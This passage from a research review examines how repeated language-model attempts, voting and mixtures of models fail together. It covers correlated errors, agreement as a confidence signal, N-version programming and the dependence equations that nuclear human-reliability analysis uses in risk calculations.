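| GPT-4.1 nano, GPQA | 80% of 50 samples | 50% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning, GPQA | 80% of 50 samples | 59% | 42% | 28% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 80% of 50 samples | 77% | 52% | 48% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 75% of 64 samples | 30% | 63% | 47% | 70% |
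| Llama-3-8B, GPQA | 75% of 64 samples | 18% | 69% | 71% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | All 8 samples | 36% | 40% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, finance | All 8 samples | 82% | 30% | 23% | 62% |
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | Score of 0.8 across versions | 90% | 9% | 6% | 34% |

Consistent answers were more reliable in every row except the one for Llama-3-8B, which was barely better than guessing on GPQA. Disagreement is often a more useful signal than agreement. In most rows, an answer without a clear consensus was more likely wrong than right, while the error rate of consistent answers ranged from 6% to 71%. An agreement threshold that works for one model and type of question can therefore fail badly for another.

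Lucky guesses also limit what agreement can show on multiple-choice tests. Althoubi derives an upper limit on AUROC by assuming that a model knows the answer to a fraction K of questions and guesses evenly on the rest. With accuracy a and a chance rate of g, K = (a − g) / (1 − g). No signal from the model can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the AUROC can be at most

K/a + ½(1 − K)g/a

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of four-option GPQA questions correctly. Under this assumption, more than half of those correct answers would be lucky guesses, so the limit is 0.735, and agreement scored 0.605. For the two Qwen3 models that Althoubi tested, agreement scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the open-ended problems of MATH-500, but 0.74 to 0.77 on GPQA.

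### Using agreement to decide what to do next

Bahuguna tested whether agreement could identify the questions that a vote would harm. The system drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if it had at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise, it held a vote among 64 samples. Accuracy was 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as when 64 samples voted on every question. None of the 22 combinations of sample size and threshold did meaningfully better.

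The design made a large gain unlikely, because when six of eight samples agree, a 64-sample vote usually picks the same answer. The rule mostly saved samples without changing the result, using 63% as many as full voting for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Avoiding the harm from voting would have required a way to detect when a confident majority was wrong, and agreement contains no information about that.

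Ding also found that stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples at the same error rate. Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well, because the larger model was no more accurate. The best such system reached 36% accuracy, compared with 40% for always using the mid-sized model.

Other confidence signals don't clearly do better. Bahuguna looked at the probability that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to its final answer letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter over the next most likely one were at least 780 million to one. The reasoning apparently settles the answer before the model writes it. Across questions, these odds were slightly higher for right answers, but they did not help choose between conflicting answers to the same question. Althoubi weighted votes by seven confidence signals in 280 combinations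 of method, model and benchmark. After correction for the number of tests, none beat a plain vote.

### Polling without a checker

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether polling can make answers more truthful when there is no way to check them. They drew 25 samples per question from five open models on four sets of yes-or-no questions, covering facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. Majority voting used 25 times as much compute as a single sample but gave no consistent gain in accuracy. Neither did four other rules based on the models' stated confidence or their predictions of how others would vote. On the forecasts, every method performed at chance.

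The results are too imprecise to rule out modest gains. Three of the sets had 100 questions each, and the expert set had 35. Voting raised accuracy on the factual questions from 74.0% to 79.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 74.8% to 77.0% for Qwen3-32B, and left the other three models almost unchanged. The 95% intervals around the voting scores extended about eight or nine points either way.

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the right answer can't win with a minority of the votes. In mathematics it often can, because wrong answers may differ from one another. In this respect, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

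In studies of self-consistency, voting raised accuracy in mathematics without any checker, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that sampling helps in mathematics because a checker can filter out wrong answers. In their own data on 128 MATH problems, the most common of 200 answers was wrong on only 4–26% of problems, depending on the model. Voting therefore seems to fail when a model's most common answer is wrong on too many questions. This can happen whether or not the answers are checkable, but without a checker the user can't tell that it has happened.

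### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi tested how reasoning affects errors by running Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, the model writes a long chain of working before it answers. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so the comparison avoids the differences in training and size between separate reasoning and non-reasoning models. Althoubi ran the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions eight times on each problem in each mode, with the same prompt and sampling settings.

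To measure the coincidence rate, Althoubi took all pairs of wrong answers to a problem and calculated the share that matched. Suppose six attempts fail with the answers 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 20. Four of the fifteen pairs match, so the rate is 0.27. The table shows averages over problems with at least two wrong answers.

| Benchmark | Answer format | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
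| MATH-500 | Open | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | Open | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | Open | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Reasoning raised the rate in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. If reasoning had no effect, all ten would increase by chance about one time in a thousand.

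With reasoning on, the models failed on fewer and harder problems, which might have raised the average rate. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where each mode had produced at least two wrong answers. The rate rose in all nine comparisons with enough such problems, by a median of 0.124. Only three of the nine intervals exclude zero, so most of the individual differences are uncertain. The evidence for a causal effect also comes from a single model family. The study's four reasoning models had higher rates on MATH-500 than its four other models, but the difference between the groups was less clear on multiple-choice tests.

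Althoubi found no clear sign that more concentrated errors made voting less useful, even though they should. How errors are spread matters mainly on problems where fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Reasoning cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average because the models were right more often. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

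The harm might still exist on the remaining problems. When only a minority of attempts were right, the right answer won the vote 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but there were too few such problems to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Agreement was also a slightly weaker confidence signal when reasoning was on. On MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger one.

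Althoubi suggests that this concentration explains why agreement failed in Bahuguna's study. It can't be the full explanation, because Bahuguna's models have no such reasoning mode. Also, when reasoning was off, wrong answers on GPQA still matched each other more than 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

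Samples could agree on a wrong answer because the model has a stable preference for it, or because samples drawn together share some other influence. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of this agreement a stable preference can explain.

1. They took batches of 32 or 50 samples in which the most common answer was wrong, and recorded its share of the votes.
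2. From other batches on the same question, they estimated how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong one.
3. They simulated independent samples with those probabilities, kept the simulated batches with a wrong consensus, and recorded the vote shares again.
4. They divided the simulated average by the real one. A result of 100% means that a fixed preference is enough to reproduce the agreement.

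In Ding's data for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a wrong consensus had about 86% of the votes on average. The simulation gave 79%, or 92% of the real figure. If wrong answers had been spread evenly over the options, the simulated share would have been below 40%. Across the GPT-4.1 models and prompts, a fixed preference reproduced 81–93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. In new tests of five open models on both benchmarks, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement.

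Different prompts probably explain at least part of the remainder in the GPT-4.1 data. The batches came from different people, so the same question might have drawn one wrong answer with one person's prompt and a different one with another's. Pooling the batches makes the estimated preference weaker than it was within any single batch. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues let preferences vary between batches, their simulation produced even more agreement on AIME than the real data. The data from the open models, which were given the same prompt throughout, had no remainder. This comparison can't separate the effect of prompts from differences between the models, but it fits the near-zero within-task dependence that Bay and Yearick measured with a fixed prompt.

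Independent samples can therefore produce a strong wrong consensus without any influence on one another.

### Where shared errors come from

None of this explains why a model prefers a particular wrong answer. Researchers have proposed several causes but isolated only some of them by experiment.

**Misleading patterns in training data** have the clearest experimental support. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on synthetic data containing misleading correlations, such as one between people's names and nationalities. As the correlation grew stronger, the models made more confident errors that followed it, and checks based on agreement became worse at detecting them. The paper also proves that, for a simplified type of model, learning to generalise well makes some reliance on such patterns unavoidable. A plain gap in knowledge should instead produce scattered guesses, unless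 a misleading pattern or some other habit pushes them in the same direction.

The order of the answer options also affects which answer wins the majority vote. Ding tested 48 GPQA questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote went to the same answer text across all three orders on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1's did on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever its content. Accuracy also fell after shuffling, from 50% to 29% for mini, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. A general tendency to avoid D doesn't explain that fall, because each letter was the right answer equally often in the original order. Option order can't explain the effect of reasoning in Althoubi's experiment, since the options were in the same order in both modes.

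Attractive wrong options are a plausible cause of agreement on wrong answers in GPQA, where the wrong options were written to be convincing. The strong preferences that Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured fit this explanation but don't test it. Testing it would require replacing the tempting option and leaving the rest of the question unchanged. Samples also agree on wrong answers when questions have no options. On the MATH problems that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, when the most common answer was wrong, it made up 65–87% of all wrong answers. On AIME the figure was 20–63%.

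The evidence on **training that narrows the range of answers** is mixed and mostly indirect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that calibration worsened in five of eight before-and-after pairs and improved in three. Neither result shows how often wrong answers coincide. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) warns that studies in this area define confidence differently and are not directly comparable.

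Althoubi's experiment isolates the effect of reasoning while the model is running. It doesn't test the effect of training, because both modes use the same trained weights. A direct test would measure the coincidence rate before and after a particular training stage. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes training in the opposite direction, by rewarding right answers that agree with the model's other samples and wrong answers that disagree with them.

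**Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys** can create self-consistent errors that are not the model's fault. Ding found a few GPQA questions that seemed ambiguous or mislabeled, including one that models consistently answered against the official key, but did not measure how common such questions were. As with the same-task correlation, faulty keys distort the results most for accurate models. In the tests of GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only 5.2% of all answers were both consistent and wrong. The questions came from professional exams with carefully checked answers, but if 2% of the keys were wrong, those keys could account for more than a third of the apparent errors.

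## What makes repeated attempts less likely to fail together?

Drawing more samples does not make a hard task easier, so to make joint failures rarer, an engineer has to change the success rates by changing the temperature, the prompt, the model or the information the model receives. Software engineers worked out in the 1980s when such a change helps.

### Why independently written programs fail together

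In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without talking to each other, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey, notes that this protects against faults only if the versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed that separate work does not guarantee independent failures. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

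P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, and the versions fail together more often than independent versions would. The same formula applies to retries by a language model, with a task in place of an input and 1 − q in place of θ. The variance is then ρμ(1 − μ).

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, considered versions that come from different development methods. If methods A and B have failure probabilities θ_A and θ_B on each input, then

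P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

With two different methods, A and B, a covariance replaces the variance. It is large if the same inputs are hard for both methods, zero if their hard inputs are unrelated, and negative if B tends to succeed where A fails. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

World C shows how much this can matter. The first model has a success rate of 0.98 on 75% of tasks and 0.26 on the other 25%. Suppose a second model has the same two success rates, but possibly on different tasks.

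| Second attempt | Both attempts fail |
|---|---|
| Same model | 13.7% |
| Other model, half of its hard tasks in common | 7.2% |
| Other model, hard tasks unrelated | 4.0% |
| Other model, no hard tasks in common | 0.8% |

The second method also has to be reliable enough to improve on repeating the first. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, E[θ_A θ_B] cannot exceed the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the two same-method pairs do on average, but it can fail together more often than a pair from the better method. If A fails 20% of the time on every task and B fails 50% of the time, two attempts by A both fail 4% of the time, while one attempt by each fails 10% of the time.

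### Knight and Leveson's experiment, with students and with AI

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the shared failures.

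*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Twenty-three models each wrote the program from the original specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115.

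Changing the programming language did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

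Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible teams of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which alone accounts for more than half of the 387 average. Voting helped much less with the shared fault. The published counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those figures, 37.5% of single programs have the fault, and 31% of three-program teams have it in a majority of their members, so voting reduces the average number of failures from this fault only from 157 to 131. Larger teams would do better because most of the programs do not have the fault.

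### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature lowers ρ, but it often makes each attempt less accurate. Liu found both effects when testing three small models at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 on two sets of questions. In QQP, the models judged whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, they judged whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Llama 3.1 8B changed the most. On QQP, its ρ fell from 0.87 to 0.23, and voting over five attempts raised accuracy by 2.6 points, where previously it had added nothing. But single-attempt accuracy fell by five points, so the model was less accurate after voting than it had been at the low temperature. The five-vote figures in the table are the single-attempt accuracy plus the measured gain.

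| Model and questions | ρ at 0.2 | ρ at 2.0 | One attempt at 0.2 | One attempt at 2.0 | Five votes at 0.2 | Five votes at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, QQP | 0.87 | 0.23 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 65.3% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QNLI | 0.88 | 0.42 | 80.7% | 75.5% | 80.8% | 78.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, QQP | 0.95 | 0.70 | 70.6% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 71.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, QNLI | 0.87 | 0.52 | 83.0% | 80.2% | 83.0% | 82.2% |
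| Qwen2.5-7B, QQP | 0.97 | 0.86 | 81.2% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, QNLI | 0.98 | 0.87 | 84.2% | 83.9% | 84.1% | 84.0% |

Only Phi-4-mini on QQP did better with five votes at the high temperature than at the low one, and by less than a point.

ρ can fall a long way without any benefit because the extra randomness may only hide a model's fixed answers. Suppose a model always gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and always gets the rest wrong, as in World B. If a higher temperature flips 30% of its answers at random, q becomes 0.7 on the first group and 0.3 on the second. Single-attempt accuracy falls to 62%, and ρ falls from 1 to 0.11. Voting can then remove the random flips, but even unlimited votes only bring accuracy back to 80%.

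A higher temperature can help more when a reliable checker selects the answer than when a vote does. If the higher temperature raises q on some task from 0 to 0.01, a few hundred attempts will probably solve that task, even though a vote would still get it wrong.

The Fermi study found that temperature had a similarly weak effect on averages. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 for four models working in teams of ten. The spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most. The error shared by all of a model's answers to a question fell by 3–4%, and the random part of the error grew by a similar amount.

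### Varying the prompt

Different prompts might help more than random noise, since a new approach could succeed where the usual one fails. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The open model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each problem, and a weighted vote chose the answer. With the same prompt for every attempt, the average score over 21 runs was 39.3. Nitarach then gave some attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Two of these prompt mixtures scored 40, and the most varied one scored 38.

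The evidence is too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity leads to worse performance. Runs with the standard prompt scored between 34 and 42, and each mixture of prompts was run only once. A single run can be misleading. For example, a prompt that told the model to write code first scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34. The results make a large gain from mixing prompts unlikely, but are compatible with a small gain or a small loss.

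The paper's explanation is that errors were already almost uncorrelated, so varied prompts had nothing left to improve. Its estimate of the correlation cannot support this. For a problem with v correct answers in N attempts, the estimate starts from the share of pairs in which both answers are correct and subtracts the square of p = v/N:

v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p² = −p(1 − p) / (N − 1)

Dividing by p(1 − p) gives −1/(N − 1), whatever the value of v. With eight attempts, the estimate is −0.143 for every problem with mixed results, even if the model's errors are strongly correlated across the whole set of problems. The calculation also excludes problems that the model solved every time or never solved, which contribute the most to ρ.

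A more convincing explanation is that the alternative prompts were weaker. When all eight attempts used the same alternative prompt, the scores were between 36 and 39. Varying the prompt helps only if it reduces shared failures enough to make up for the weaker prompts.

Fortuna and Bertalanič had slightly more success with Fermi questions. They gave each of five agents a different template for breaking the question into parts, which reduced the team's error by 4.6%. The reduction was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for having tested six prompt changes. In the models that ran both versions, rewriting the prompt for all agents at once reduced error by 0.20 orders of magnitude, about twice as much as the separate templates did. A better prompt can therefore reduce error more than a variety of prompts, because it reduces errors that all the attempts share.

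### Switching to a different model

A second model may have different weak points from the first. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this on 18,000 simulated retail and finance tasks, with their main hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. In each task, one agent handed its work to a second, and ordinary code checked whether each agent followed its rules. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran one of three models, each on 6,000 tasks: the same model, a smaller model from the same company, or a model from Google.

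When both agents ran the same model, the first failed on 39% of tasks and the second on 37%. Both failed on 2,177 (90%) of the 2,418 tasks where at least one failed. If their failures had been independent, that share would have been about 24%.

The overlap fell to 74% with the smaller model from the same company and to 79% with the Google model. These percentages are hard to compare because the smaller model failed much more often, on 51% of tasks. Many of its extra failures came on tasks where the first agent had succeeded, which reduces the overlap even if the two agents' failures are just as closely linked.

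The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. The ratio was about 780 for two copies of the same model, 130 for two models from the same company and 110 for models from different companies. Changing the model clearly lowered the ratio, but the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that using a different company's model would reduce the association further, and report that this prediction failed. They tried only one substitute model from each company, so the result does not show that the company never matters.

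The handoff probably causes some of the joint failures, because a mistake in the first agent's output can spoil the second agent's input. In a smaller follow-up test, Grok 4.5 took the first position and Mistral Small stayed in the second. Mistral Small then failed on 5.9% of tasks, compared with 37% when it followed another copy of itself. But it failed on all 33 tasks where Grok had failed.

In other secondary tests, three agents worked on the same task without seeing each other's output, which avoided this problem. Two agents running the same model both failed on 83–85% of the tasks where either failed. Replacing one of them with the Google model reduced this to about 64%. Most of the overlap therefore remains even without a handoff. All these tests used a temperature of 0.2, which probably made copies of the same model more alike than at ordinary settings.

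### Why mixing models has limited benefits

Different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

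Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers slightly more often. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models from different companies would agree on about 74% of their shared errors if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. The questions could explain part of this trend, since the few that accurate models get wrong may more often have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

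Even apparently unrelated models can make nearly identical errors. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

These shared errors limit what a panel of models can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of samples, nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

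The answer key may exaggerate this. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On those items, the models may share a reasonable reading that was not the most popular one. Human annotators had an effective number of 5.8 on the same items, but their own majority defined the right answer.

On the main set, a majority vote of the panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But identifying the best judge requires an answer key. Without one, the panel would be a good choice, since the average judge was right 67.5% of the time on the main set.

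In other studies, mixing models also did better than the average model in the mix but rarely better than the best one. Littlewood and Miller's formula implies a similar result for pairs.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures drawn from 15 models on Fermi questions. The errors of single answers correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 within the same model. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average of the five single-model teams, but no mixture was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model. The average accuracy of a mixture's members predicted its error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors predicted very little of it.

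In Liu's experiments, choosing a model at random for each attempt lowered ρ and made voting more useful. On QQP, five votes raised the accuracy of one mixture of Llama and Qwen by 5.2 points to 77.9%, but Qwen alone got about 81% with a single attempt. The best mixture on QNLI reached 84.4%, compared with about 84.2% for Qwen alone. Liu selected that mixture from many using the same questions, so this small advantage may be due to chance.

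The evidence for mixing is somewhat better for computer code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt to write programs for 224 contest problems. A team of programs passed a test if most of its members did, and it solved a problem only if it passed every test. Teams of five raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. Teams whose programs all came from the same model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

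The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Programs from different models still failed the same tests far more often than expected by chance. Nogueira and colleagues read the faulty code and found that even programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake. They calculated the possible gain as if all of a problem's tests were equally hard, so the actual gain falls short partly because some tests are difficult for any program.

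### Information that resampling cannot supply

More samples give a better estimate of how often a model produces each answer, but they don't provide new evidence about which answer is right. A test result provides that evidence because it depends on what the task requires, so it can raise the success rate on a task where the model would otherwise keep failing.

In Littlewood and Miller's terms, a retry with feedback is a second method with its own success rates. Feedback helps most if it raises the success rate on tasks where first attempts fail. In the earlier population, 13% of tasks are impossible and q is about 0.92 on the rest, so two fresh attempts both fail 13.7% of the time. If an error message raised the success rate to 50% on the impossible tasks and changed nothing on the others, a first attempt and a retry with the message would both fail 7.1% of the time.

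The information has to address the cause of the error. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list the factors in a Fermi estimate and used a calculator to multiply them. This increased the team's error by 0.54 orders of magnitude, because the models' mistakes were in the choice of factors, not the arithmetic. Adding a fixed list of reference values made the estimates even worse. The study did not test looking up facts for each question, a more natural use of a search tool.

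Fortuna and Bertalanič also corrected the models' estimates with a formula fitted to questions with known answers. With this correction, a team of thirty agents had 4.3% less error than a single agent, up from 1.5% without it. The formula removed each model's general tendency to guess too high but left its errors on individual questions almost unchanged.

Answers from other copies of the same model add little, because they contain the same errors. After agents read their teammates' estimates for three rounds, the shared part of the error had fallen by only 0.9%. Agents that revised their own answers without seeing those of other agents improved by at least as much.

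A second model used as a checker can make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

Tests that a model writes for itself carry a similar risk. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a model that confused the two kinds of circle could easily make the same mistake when working out a test's expected result, and its faulty program would then pass. A test case from a separate, correct program would expose the mistake.

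## How does dependence between retries enter a risk calculation?

A risk model breaks an accident into events that must all happen, estimates the probability of each, and multiplies the estimates. For example, a security flaw in AI-written code reaches users only if two reviews both miss it. If each review misses 10% of flaws, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both miss. But the 1% figure is correct only if the second review also misses 10% of the flaws that got past the first. If it misses half of them, because some flaws are hard to catch in any review, the chance that both miss is 5%.

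The error can be much larger when failures are rare. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, give the example of an operator who must reopen two neighbouring valves after maintenance. The operator has a 1% chance of forgetting each valve, and will certainly forget both if they forget one. Assuming independence puts the chance of forgetting both at one in 10,000, but the true chance is one in 100. Multiplication still works if each factor is the probability of an event given the events before it.

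### The chance of a second failure

Let p be the probability that one attempt fails, averaged over tasks, and let ρ be the same-task correlation.

By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, both attempts fail with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Dividing by p, the probability of the first failure, gives

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = p + ρ(1 − p)

A first failure raises the probability of a second from p to p + ρ(1 − p). After a success, the next attempt fails with probability p(1 − ρ), which keeps the overall failure rate at p. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same relation to an AI system and its auditor. The probability that both miss a fault rises linearly from p² at ρ = 0 to p at ρ = 1, where the auditor catches no faults that the system misses.

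When p is small, the conditional probability is close to ρ, so a retry can reduce the risk by a factor of at most 1/ρ. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and an engineer improves the model until p falls from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of two failures falls tenfold, from about 0.5% to 0.05%, whereas it would fall a hundredfold if the failures were independent.

### The same equation for human error

Engineers use THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, to estimate how often people at a nuclear plant will make mistakes. The standard reference for it is Swain and Guttmann's handbook (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report NUREG/CR-1278). THERP has five levels of dependence between two actions (zero, low, moderate, high and complete), with an equation for each. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as one weighted average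 of p and 1, which is the equation above if ρ is the weight on 1.

| Dependence level | THERP equation | ρ | Second failure, p = 0.01 | Both fail, p = 0.01 | Second failure, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.53 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 0.57 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
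| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The match is only algebraic and provides no evidence about language models. Swain and Guttmann used their judgement about people to choose the levels, and wanted values that would give believable results for nuclear plants. They rejected weights of 25%, 50% and 75% because even low dependence would have raised the chance of two 1% failures both happening from one in 10,000 to one in 400. They called their final values "interim", but Yang and Park report that engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

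Yang and Park tried to measure the weight from mistakes students made while operating a simulated nuclear plant. For the eight pairs of actions they list, it ranged from 20% to 100%. These estimates are weak, since each comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures. Yang and Park also assumed that without dependence the second action would fail 0.1% of the time, although students failed the first action in 6–33% of trials. With such a low baseline, frequent but unrelated failures look like dependence. If students failed the second action 25% of the time regardless of the first, the method would still give a weight of about 25%.

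The causes of dependence also differ between people and models. Swain and Guttmann describe a person checking the arithmetic on a tax return. They assume high dependence if the person repeats the same calculation at once, low dependence if the person adds the column in the other direction, and zero dependence the next day, when the person has forgotten the figures. But they expect the person to misread an ambiguous instruction the same way each time. A language model starting a fresh attempt has no memory of the last one. Its repeated failures come from the task, so they are more like the misread instruction.

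The weight equals the correlation only if both actions have the same failure probability, as two fresh attempts by one model do. If the probabilities are p₁ and p₂, THERP's equations for failure and success together give the second action an overall failure rate of (1 − w)p₂ + wp₁, where w is the weight. In one handbook example, a system needs a third valve that an operator fails to restore 5% of the time. High dependence on a more reliable action lowers that rate to 3%, and the system's estimated failure probability falls from 0.051 to 0.038. If 5% were a measured overall rate, the system's failure probability could not be below 0.05, because the system needs that valve.

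Newer guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses an equation of the same form. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, ask how the first failure changes the conditions for the second action, such as the time left, the operators' understanding of the situation or the equipment available. In their quick screening method, each relevant change has an impact value P_d. With one such change, an action that would otherwise fail with probability P₂ fails with probability P₂ + P_d(1 − P₂).

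This method does not lower the failure probability after a success, which is reasonable if P₂ describes an operator under normal conditions. But for a language model, p is usually a measured average that already includes the hard tasks, so raising it after failures without lowering it after successes would count those tasks twice.

### Three or more attempts

Suppose a model fails 10% of its attempts and ρ is 0.5. After one failure, the next attempt fails with probability 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Three estimates of the chance that three attempts all fail are:

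- **Independence:** 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- **A constant conditional probability:** 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.030.
- **The Beta model of task difficulty:** 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.0385.

The last factor rises to 0.70 in the Beta model because the second failure is further evidence of a hard task. Written in terms of p and ρ, the model's chance of another failure after k failures is

(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

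With these numbers, the fourth attempt fails 77.5% of the time after three failures, and the tenth fails 91% of the time after nine.

Assuming a constant conditional probability gives the lowest possible estimate of the risk for a given p and ρ. Among tasks where the first attempt failed, the average failure rate is 0.55. The chance that the next two attempts both fail is the average of the squared rates, which is at least 0.55² and equals it only if every task that can fail has the same failure rate.

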